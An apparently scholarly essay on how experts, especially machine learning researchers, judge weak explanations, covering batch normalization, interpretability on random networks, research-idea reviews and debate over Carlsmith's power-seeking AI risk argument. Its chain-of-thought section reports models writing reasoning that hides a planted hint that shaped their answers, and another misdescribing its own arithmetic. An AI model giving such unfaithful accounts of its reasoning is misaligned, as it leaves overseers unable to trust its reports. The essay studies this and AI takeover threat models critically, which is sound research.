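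It also means that the result depends on the model. If a newer model answered nearly every question correctly, the same participants could guess 17 and underestimate it. Those who rated their own technical understanding highly might still be no better than the others at judging how reliable the answers were.

The second study, with 452 people, paid participants for accurate self-assessment, included its own group without AI, and found the same pattern. But the literacy scale is a self-report measure for non-experts, so a high score is closer to the self-perceived expertise in the finance study than to the training of a machine learning researcher. Participants also judged their answers to logic questions, and nobody asked them to explain how a language model works.

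### From overrated knowledge to accepted explanations

People who overrate their understanding of a mechanism may be easily satisfied by an explanation that only names it. Consider the claim that a drug relieves pain "by modulating ion channels". Readers who know they don't understand how this works will notice that the claim doesn't explain it. A pharmacologist who wrongly feels able to fill in the missing steps may treat the phrase as shorthand for them and read on. Shiffrin and colleagues add that trust in a source can lead readers to mistake its shallow explanation for a deep one.

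No published experiment appears to have measured how much readers overrate their grasp of a mechanism and then had them judge explanations that only name it. The closest evidence comes from Cruz and Lombrozo, whose lay readers were less satisfied with circular jargon after trying to write an explanation themselves. Writing also exposes the illusion of explanatory depth, so the readers may have become stricter because they discovered what they didn't know. But the result doesn't show that the readers who most overrated their understanding were the easiest to satisfy before they wrote.

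Losing confidence could also make people easier to persuade. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (Meyers and others, 2020), people tried to explain an economic issue, such as how trade with China affects the American economy, and then learned what either economists or members of the public thought. After failing to explain the issue, they revised their opinions more in response to the economists than to the public. The same happened when they had tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off.

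Deferring to economists about trade is sensible, but the same humility may mislead someone who reads "modulating ion channels", because they could assume that the writer knows the missing steps. The title of a thesis by Humiston (2023), *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, suggests that exposing the illusion can also make people less open to persuasion, so the effect may depend on the circumstances.

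An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning specialists to three groups. Before reading about a mechanism, one group would try to explain it, another would try to explain an unrelated mechanism, and the third would explain nothing. All of them would then rate two explanations, one that gives the mechanism's steps and one that only names it. If specialists find the second explanation satisfying because they overrate their knowledge of the mechanism, ratings of it should fall mainly in the first group. If a general loss of confidence makes readers defer to the writer, explaining an unrelated mechanism could raise ratings of the second explanation.

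## Machine learning researchers judging explanations in their own field

Machine learning researchers can check explanations in their field more easily than most specialists can in theirs. If someone claims that one part of a system causes a result, a researcher can often test the claim by changing that part and running the system again. Their training should therefore protect them well from empty explanations in machine learning. Nobody appears to have tested this the way Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested neuroscientists. The evidence comes instead from one famous explanation that failed, from user studies, and from what researchers write and how they score ideas.

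### What batch normalization computes

A neural network passes data through a series of layers, each of which does a simple calculation using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the network's errors. In 2015 Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization, an extra calculation between layers that makes training faster and more stable.

At each step, the network processes a small batch of examples. Batch normalization takes each value *x* that a layer produces and compares it with the same value for the rest of the batch:

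output = γ × (*x* − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation) + β

Training adjusts γ and β along with the other parameters. Suppose a value is 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the four examples in a batch. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the fraction gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an update to an earlier layer changes the values to 12, 14, 16 and 18, the fraction gives the same four numbers.

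Ioffe and Szegedy attributed batch normalization's success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". When training updates one layer, the inputs to the next layer change, so the next layer has to keep adapting. The method supposedly holds those inputs steady, which lets the later layers learn faster.

This explanation was convincing because the method plainly worked and the arithmetic does cancel some changes, as in the example. The name also sounds like an established idea. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, point out that "covariate shift" already had a narrower meaning in statistics, in which the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and correct answers does not. The new usage became so common that Google Scholar listed the batch normalization paper first in searches for "covariate shift".

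A reader who worked through the formula could have doubted the explanation, because the outputs have a mean of β and a standard deviation equal to the size of γ, and training keeps changing both. The explanation could still be right, since changes in two numbers may be easier to keep up with than changes in all the parameters of the earlier layers. But the doubt meant that someone had to measure how steady the inputs were. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that the 2015 paper never specified how to measure the change.

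### Putting the shift back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation that batch normalization works by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They trained an image classifier with batch normalization, adding random noise to the normalized values. The noise had a different mean and spread at every training step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting. If the explanation were right, the noise should have removed the benefit of batch normalization.

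| Network | Stability of layer inputs | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Baseline | Slowest of the three that trained |
| With batch normalization | Barely different from plain | Much better |
| With batch normalization, then noise | Less stable than plain | Nearly as good as without noise |
| Plain, with the same noise | Deliberately unstable | Failed entirely |

The noisy network had less stable inputs than the plain one and still trained much better. Unstable inputs clearly can harm a plain network, as the last row shows, and a defender of the original idea could cite this. Perhaps batch normalization helps networks tolerate shifting inputs, but the 2015 paper gave a different explanation, that the method reduces the shift.

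Santurkar and colleagues also considered whether the mean and spread of the inputs were the wrong things to measure. Training changes a layer's parameters according to a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error fastest. They calculated each layer's gradient before and after updating the layers below it, and defined internal covariate shift as the difference:

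shift = ‖gradient before − gradient after‖

By this measure, networks with batch normalization had at least as much shift as plain ones. The difference was greatest in simplified 25-layer networks, where the plain version had almost no shift, while the two gradients in the version with batch normalization were almost uncorrelated.

Their own explanation is that batch normalization smooths the relationship between the parameters and the error. The gradient then stays accurate over a longer distance, so training can safely take larger steps. Three other normalization methods also smoothed this relationship, and networks trained about as well with them, even though they made layer inputs less stable than in networks without normalization.

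This account rests on clear definitions and measurements, but it may be incomplete. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) also describes work in which batch normalization helps by making one type of network rely on shorter paths through its layers early in training. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) derives a smoothing effect that is considerable only in certain situations.

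Unlike an irrelevant sentence about the frontal lobes, the failed explanation offered a plausible cause, so a specialist couldn't dismiss it as padding. Its weakness was a lack of evidence. According to Santurkar and colleagues, it was still the most widely accepted explanation in 2018, when the original paper had more than 6,000 citations, though many of those must have been for the method. Nobody surveyed researchers about whether they believed the explanation, or compared them with outsiders. Expertise didn't stop a poorly supported explanation from spreading, but we can't tell from this case whether experts were harder to convince than other readers would have been.

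### Speculation written as fact

Lipton and Steinhardt use internal covariate shift as their main example of speculation presented as explanation. Readers treat such speculation as authoritative because it appears in a scientific paper by presumed experts. Lipton and Steinhardt quote a later paper that calls it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to optimize. A researcher who reads this claim in several papers may count each one as independent support, even though they all repeat the same guess. Experiments on illusory truth also found that repetition alone makes statements seem truer.

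Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize "mathiness", mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying anything. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague's advice to add equations to a paper because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth, even when they are hard to follow. Steinhardt admits to including a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the algorithm in the paper. Another example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular training method. It includes a theorem about simpler problems than those people mostly use Adam for, and other researchers later found the proof wrong.

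An irrelevant equation didn't impress the scientists and engineers in Eriksson's study. But a theorem in a machine learning paper is usually at least on topic, and a hurried reviewer may not check whether it supports the main claim. One colleague's advice is weak evidence about how reviewers behave, though, and Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples to illustrate a point, without estimating how common these habits are.

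They recommend that writers label speculation. The paper that introduced dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, compares it at length to sexual reproduction. The comparison is kept in a section called "Motivation", where readers can enjoy it without mistaking it for a finding.

### Data scientists and altered charts

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists use two tools meant to explain a model's predictions. One tool displays a type of model that adds up a separate effect for each input, such as age or education. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a more complex model's prediction among its inputs. Both produce charts showing which inputs matter most.

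In the first study, 11 data scientists at a large technology company used one of the tools to examine a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Kaur and colleagues had planted four faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. They counted any sign of confusion or suspicion about a fault as catching it, yet participants caught only 11 of a possible 44. Participants' average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7. One participant noticed the jump at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

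The second study was a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Comparing the two groups measures how well respondents could tell sound explanations from nonsense.

Participants who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they noticed something. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, no more likely to voice suspicion, and just as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for deployment. Similarly, the clinicians who read spun abstracts rated a trial as less rigorous but still overestimated the treatment's benefit.

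Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis represented on charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% could do so for charts of the whole model. Even so, participants who read values off the charts more accurately were also more confident that they understood them (a correlation of 0.49). But finding the third most important input on a chart is much easier than understanding what "important" means there.

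People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call these last two correlations strong, but at −0.17 and −0.27 they account for only about 3% and 7% of the variation. The analysis was also exploratory. One participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in income around age 38, while another with four years saw nothing wrong in an altered chart.

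Anyone who rated their machine learning experience at 3 or more out of 7 could take the survey, and it had no comparison group without experience. The results therefore show only that people who work with these models can miss a nonsensical explanation of one, not that specialists do worse than laypeople.

### Numbers without labels

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups were similar in age and level of education, whereas differences in these were a problem in the 2008 neuroscience study.

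Participants watched three robots cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three made the same moves but commented on them differently. One gave reasons in plain English, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its moves ("I will stand still"). The third displayed five unlabelled numbers, which were the program's estimates of how good each available move was. The program used these estimates to choose a move, but they don't show why one move is better than another.

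Both groups generally ranked the robot that gave reasons highest, but they differed on the other two. The odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were 2.15 times as great among the AI students as among the online workers, who preferred the robot that announced its moves. These two results are not independent, because participants had to rank the three robots without ties. The AI students rated the numerical robot as more intelligent than the announcing one, although they found it harder to understand. Several wrote that the numbers must come from an algorithm, or that they could use them to debug the robot, while admitting that they didn't know what the numbers meant.

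The numbers also impressed the online workers, some because they couldn't understand them. The two groups' rankings of the numerical robot didn't differ significantly on intelligence alone. They differed most clearly on how understandable the robot seemed, and there the students' judgment may have been justified. The students had studied this type of program and taken exams on it, and a few worked out that the robot always chose the move with the highest number. An engineer who knew what the numbers were could use them to find some faults. Ehsan and colleagues have a stronger case against students who inferred greater intelligence from the display, since the same program controlled all three robots.

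These participants were students. Like the Turkish medical students, they may have learned which explanations carry authority before they learned to judge them. No study has tracked whether the preference for numbers fades among working researchers.

### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, face a harder version of this problem because their methods can produce convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis identified places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. Some places matched by chance because the researchers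 tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing everything it had learned with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found some internal activity that tracked whether a review was positive, with p-values below 0.05. They also trained a probe, a simple program that predicts a property of the text from the model's internal activity, and it did better than guessing.

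Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations. The probe's success is harder to deal with because it isn't due to chance. A random network can scramble the words of a review without destroying the information in them, so a probe may still pick some of it out. It is a mistake to conclude from this that the network computes sentiment, because the probe shows only that sentiment can be worked out from the network's activity. Researchers can avoid this mistake by running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and counting only what the trained one adds. For probes, this eliminates some false discoveries and makes other effects much smaller.

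The paper cites similar failures across the field. Maps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision can look just as sensible after researchers randomize the network. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can label, also find apparently meaningful features in random networks. Even methods that intervene on a network's parts can yield many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour that all fit the data, so a reader who sees only one has no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

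This evidence concerns the methods more than their readers, since nobody measured how many researchers believed a false explanation. But it does show a limit to the protection that neuroscientists had in 2008. They could tell when a true statement explained nothing, but that skill doesn't help when the statement is false and a standard analysis appears to support it.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

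Language models can write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that leads to an answer. It usually reads smoothly and looks like an explanation of how the model reached the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that researchers trust chains of thought too much.

Several experiments have compared the reasoning steps a model writes with what influenced its answer. In some, researchers slipped a suggested answer into the question. Models usually adopted it and wrote reasoning that led to it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It described adding the digits and carrying the one, but an analysis of its internal activity found that it had combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations.

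Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought and had GPT-4o classify them. In 244 of them, researchers treated the written reasoning as making their own system interpretable. The monthly share of papers making some claim of this kind ranged from 17% to 37% between May 2024 and May 2025, with no clear decline, although evidence against such claims had been available since 2023. The claim was more common in papers on self-driving vehicles (17 of 27) and medicine (16 of 42).

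The count is approximate. GPT-4o's answers matched a manual check on 83 of 100 papers, and they may have been influenced by its instructions, which began with the claim that chain-of-thought is not interpretable. False positives were rare, at 5%, so the total probably isn't much too high.

The 244 papers may not all contain a mistake. Lipton and Steinhardt note that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning. Someone who calls a medical system interpretable may mean only that a doctor can read its stated reasons and check them against a textbook. That is useful even if the model reached its diagnosis some other way. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this view but worry that it leads people to trust the system too much.

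Researchers also disagree about what the experiments with planted suggestions prove. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) reports more than 9,000 test cases of this kind and concludes that models systematically underreport what influenced them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the suggestion. An explanation can leave out one cause and still describe others correctly. But the suggestion may be the most important cause for a reader who wants to know why the model gave its answer, and nothing in the text shows that it is missing.

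### Research ideas before and after the work

Two linked studies compared specialists' judgement of research ideas with how those ideas turned out. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated a mix of these and AI-written ideas without knowing which were which. The raters judged the AI ideas more novel but slightly less feasible.

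Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 19 written by humans and 24 generated by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 specialists reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

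| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the projects were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up slightly below the human ideas, but the difference was not significant when the analysis used one average score per idea. Because the AI system is now old, the result is more useful as evidence about the reviewers than about the quality of ideas from current models. The reviewers' first impressions poorly predicted how the projects would turn out. Correlations between the scores before and after were mostly weak, and the one for excitement about AI ideas was negative.

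Many of the first reviewers' judgements were conditional, so polished proposals had not simply fooled them. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was "pretty hard to predict". The first reviewers also rarely commented on missing comparisons, flawed measures or high computing costs, which the later reviewers noticed once they had the results.

Ambitious plans probably raised some of the first scores. One AI idea included a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an automatic evaluation instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human judgement. In total, six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a human evaluation this way. But when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still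 fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Unequal effort may also have contributed to the larger fall, since people spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one, although reviewers rated the code quality equally.

The drop in novelty scores is the most puzzling, because a failed experiment doesn't make an idea less original. The first reviewers may have mistaken unfamiliar wording for originality, or the later reviewers may have let disappointing results lower all their scores. The scores for human ideas don't show which explanation is right, because neither novelty nor effectiveness fell. It would help to ask reviewers to search for similar earlier papers and list them before scoring novelty, since disappointing results would have less influence on a written list.

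### One reader and a whole field

Machine learning researchers could fairly reply that people in their own field found all these errors. Santurkar and colleagues work in machine learning, as do Lipton and Steinhardt, who stress that they write as insiders. Interpretability researchers ran the tests on random networks, and language researchers spent months finding out whether the ideas they had praised would work. This kind of checking gives the field some protection against appealing but empty explanations.

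But individual protection is different from collective protection. An individual is protected if they notice a bad explanation when they read it. A field can be protected even if almost none of its members are. Suppose each reader has a probability *q* of noticing an error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* readers notices is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If only 1% of readers would notice an error in a paper, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 readers will. The field may then correct the error even if every other reader was taken in, so a good record of correction is weak evidence of how well any one researcher judges a new paper.

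The formula also makes the field look better than it is, because researchers don't judge independently. They take similar courses and read the same papers, so they may all miss the same problem. Anyone who does notice it must then design a test, publish it and persuade others to read it. The known cases include only problems that somebody caught, so they can't show how many remain.

Correction also takes time. Three years passed between the batch normalization paper and the experiment with noise, which used a standard image classifier and could have been done much earlier. Researchers who read the explanation in the meantime had only their own judgement to rely on. The correction did later reach surveys and textbooks. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, for example, mentions internal covariate shift only as the method's original purpose and then analyses smoothing. Other corrections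 have spread less well. Claims that written reasoning makes models interpretable were about as common in 2025 as in 2024. Researchers showed in 2018 that some image explanations change little when the network is randomized, yet newer methods later failed similar tests.

A field's ability to catch empty explanations also depends on whether someone can test them. Researchers settled a question about batch normalization by adding noise to a network, which they could not have done by reading carefully. Many alignment arguments are about systems that nobody has built, so researchers have to rely much more on their own reading to judge them.

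## Machine learning researchers judging alignment arguments

One of the most detailed alignment arguments is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it while working for the funder Open Philanthropy.

### Six premises and the training each one needs

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and they understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. Because power helps with almost any objective, such systems would by default have a reason to seek it. AI safety researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Carlsmith turns this worry into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

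| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Training that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | Machine learning, forecasting |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to do so. | 80% | Economics |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | Machine learning, decision theory |
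| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Machine learning, economics, security |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | Politics, security, forecasting |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of humanity's future. | 95% | Ethics |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised this estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and asks readers to treat all of the numbers as very tentative.

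The last column is only a rough guide, because most of the premises mix several fields. A machine learning researcher can contribute most to the third premise, which depends on whether training gives a system the objectives its makers intended. That premise also involves decision theory, because someone has to work out which objectives make power worth seeking. The fifth premise depends heavily on how governments would respond to a trillion-dollar accident, which a researcher can't work out from knowing how networks learn. Ballantyne calls questions like these hybridized.

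The sixth premise hardly involves machine learning. A reader who expects AI systems to create a good future without human control could accept the first five premises and still reject it. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith describes the sixth premise as largely a matter of philosophy or ethics.

### Where informed readers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked people from several fields to review the report and give their own probabilities. The table lists the twelve public reviews from highest overall estimate to lowest.

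| Reviewer | Field | Premise 3 | Premise 5 | All six by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | AI alignment | 95% | – | Above 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Philosophy, AI forecasting | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | Forecasting | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosophy | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | Machine learning | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosophy | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
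| David Wallace | Philosophy of physics | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous | Software engineering in AI research | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous | Academic computer science | – | Far below 1% | Below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | Philosophy | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

A reviewer's field is a poor predictor of their estimate. Among the five reviewers with a background in philosophy, the highest estimate is about three million times the lowest. The three who work in machine learning, software or computer science gave estimates from 9% to less than 0.001%.

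Thorstad's overall estimate is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's original 5%. They disagree most about the third premise, how hard it is to control what AI systems aim for, which accounts for a factor of 400. The fifth premise, whether people would lose control permanently, accounts for another factor of 80, and knowledge of machine learning would not settle that question.

The reviewers had different knowledge and assumptions, so the wide spread in their responses doesn't show that any of them was persuaded by an empty argument. Their views also aren't a representative sample of expert opinion. Open Philanthropy chose some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, and it didn't prioritize learning how machine learning researchers in particular would react.

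Twenty-one superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, also reviewed the report. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) but much lower probabilities for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Their overall estimate was 1%. These skilled forecasters were therefore no more sceptical than Carlsmith about the technical difficulty, but they were more optimistic about what would happen afterwards.

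The form of the argument may have affected everyone's numbers. Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the overall estimate they gave directly. Similarly, in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel is surprised that his probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of percent.

Small errors compound when people multiply probabilities. If someone gives six premises 80% each when 90% would be right, the product is 26% instead of 53%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland worries that the way Carlsmith's report divides up the risk leads Carlsmith, reviewers and readers to underestimate it. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the concern that multiplying so many premises biases estimates downwards. But a direct guess at the overall risk could be the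 mistake instead, because a vivid story can seem more likely than its parts allow. Splitting an argument into steps can therefore change how likely an informed reader thinks the conclusion is, without adding any evidence about AI.

### Which introductions machine learning researchers prefer

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot study of how machine learning researchers react to introductions to AI safety. They recruited 28 people from a random selection of authors at three leading machine learning conferences. The participants rated several readings and talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they found them.

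Blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first overall. A talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, another machine learning researcher, came next, followed by pieces by the AI researchers John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Participants tended not to like the more philosophical material by Ajeya Cotra and Carlsmith, and Carlsmith's came last. In their comments, some asked for empirical evidence and for material by AI researchers, and some complained about philosophy and speculation.

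These preferences could reflect a sound demand for evidence. Machine learning researchers have seen experiments refute plausible explanations of neural networks, so they have good reason to discount untested claims. If so, their training protects them from empty explanations, but it may also make them reject sound arguments about things that nobody can test yet.

But the researchers may have liked what looked familiar. A reading by a well-known author that used the vocabulary of a conference paper could feel more credible to them even if it contained no more evidence than a philosopher's essay. In that case, the technical style has its own appeal, and insiders are the most exposed to it.

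The pilot's results are consistent with both possibilities because the readings differed in evidence, style, author and message. Steinhardt's posts mainly argue that large AI systems behave differently from small ones, and only part of the fourth and last post is about risk. Participants may have liked them because there was less to object to. But Gates's talk did well even though it was all about alignment and existential risk and Gates wasn't an AI researcher. It presented a survey of people much like the participants, which could have appealed to them either as evidence or because it was familiar. The participants probably also knew that Gates was running the study.

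A better test would keep the content the same and vary the presentation. For example, all readers could see the same essay, with half of them seeing a machine learning professor's name on it and the other half a philosopher's.

### Knowing the terms

Machine learning researchers are often newcomers to the alignment literature. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and of 33% for the alignment problem itself. (The abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

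Field also asked about machine learning terms. 41% of the experts had at most heard of Markov random fields, which Stanford teaches in its machine learning courses. So part of the result is that experts don't know the specialist terms of neighbouring subfields, whether or not those subfields deal with safety.

Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree somewhat less with the claims that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" (r = −0.30) and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks (r = −0.23). These correlations account for about 9% and 5% of the variation in the answers. Familiarity with the alignment problem was barely related to either view.

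Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research, as opposed to disagreeing with it. That may be true of some sceptics, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. In addition, the sample includes about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They know the terms and are far more worried than the rest, so a handful of people could produce much of a correlation this small. (Their published averages on the belief questions are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them answered.)

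Field also assigned each participant at random to read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts clearly changed participants' views, but only 87 participants got that far, or about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed small or moderate effects. One unimpressed reader wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

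People can know a term without understanding the argument behind it. Participants rated their own familiarity, and the list contained no invented terms, like "pre-rated stocks" in the finance study, to expose overclaiming. People can also have the idea without knowing the term. Most of the experts hardly knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems.

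### Suggestive names

AI vocabulary may mislead insiders more than outsiders, because insiders use it every day. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned colleagues against naming parts of a program after what they hoped those parts would do. Someone who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. He proposed renaming it something like G0034 and checking whether it still seemed impressive.

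Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a similar criticism of alignment terms in 2024. "Reward", for example, sounds like something an AI system wants. In reinforcement learning, it is a number that determines how training changes the system, and whether the system ends up wanting high numbers is a separate question. A reader who confuses the two meanings accepts that the system wants reward without having seen an argument for it.

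In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues applied this kind of criticism to research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its makers didn't intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and read human abilities into the animals' behaviour. They urged researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

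Words such as "goal" and "reward" have familiar everyday meanings, unlike the jargon in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, and those meanings can hide a gap in an argument. Knowledge of machine learning should help anyone who replaces such a word with its technical definition, but a researcher who has used the word for years may see no need to do so. Nobody has tested this on researchers.

Mental words can also be the most accurate short description available. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread. If an AI system is trying to get more computing power, blocking one route should lead it to look for another, whereas contamination doesn't look for routes at all. Researchers can test that prediction, using control conditions in which the system has no reason to look for another route. "Trying" is an accurate and useful description if the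 system reliably looks for other routes when blocked, but an overstatement if it does so only once, in a scenario that researchers designed to provoke it.

Carlsmith takes some precautions of this kind. His report does not rely on the idea that AI systems maximize a "utility function", and readers who dislike the word "intelligence" may substitute a list of abilities such as planning and learning. But "planning" turned out to be less clear. In the comments on the reviews, Garfinkel asks about two versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One searches through possible future moves before choosing, while the other plays the move its trained network rates highest, without searching.

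Garfinkel would say that only the version with search is planning, because its choice improves with more time. Carlsmith uses a looser definition, on which a system plans if something like simulations of the future help determine what it does. A network could in principle do that internally. Garfinkel grants that this is conceivable, but thinks it would take a network with a huge number of layers. Carlsmith eventually named the two meanings "Joe-planning" and "Ben-planning" and explained which one the argument about seeking power depends on. This is roughly McDermott's test, and it made the argument clearer. But it took a long exchange between two people who had studied the report closely, and most readers of an alignment argument never have such an exchange.

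### How often safety researchers agree

People who work on AI safety full time should be better than other machine learning researchers at judging work in the area. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much these specialists agree with one another. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

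The table shows how often researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other preferred the same proposal from a pair. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion, and scores at least two points apart | 77% |

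The last row gives the estimate for the 92 pairs in the final benchmark, which is meant for testing AI models. To calculate this estimate, Baig and colleagues often had to compare one researcher's score for one proposal with another researcher's score for the other. For 50 pairs, somebody else had scored both proposals, and agreement on those pairs was 83%, according to their summary of the project.

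Safety researchers mostly agree when one of them feels sure after a discussion and sees a large difference. On a first reading, they agreed barely more often than chance. One person supplied 38 of the benchmark's 92 labels.

An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. Some were about substance. In 23% the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. But in 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Almost a third of the disagreements came from problems that more careful reading, a literature search or clearer writing could have fixed.

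High agreement wouldn't rule out allure either, because researchers with similar training may like the same irrelevant features. Baig and colleagues told the raters to focus on the concepts and not just pick out text that sounded AI-written, but they didn't test whether the raters did so. An AI model had also polished every proposal into the same format. That probably kept differences in style small, which is good for a benchmark but makes it hard to learn how style affects the scores.

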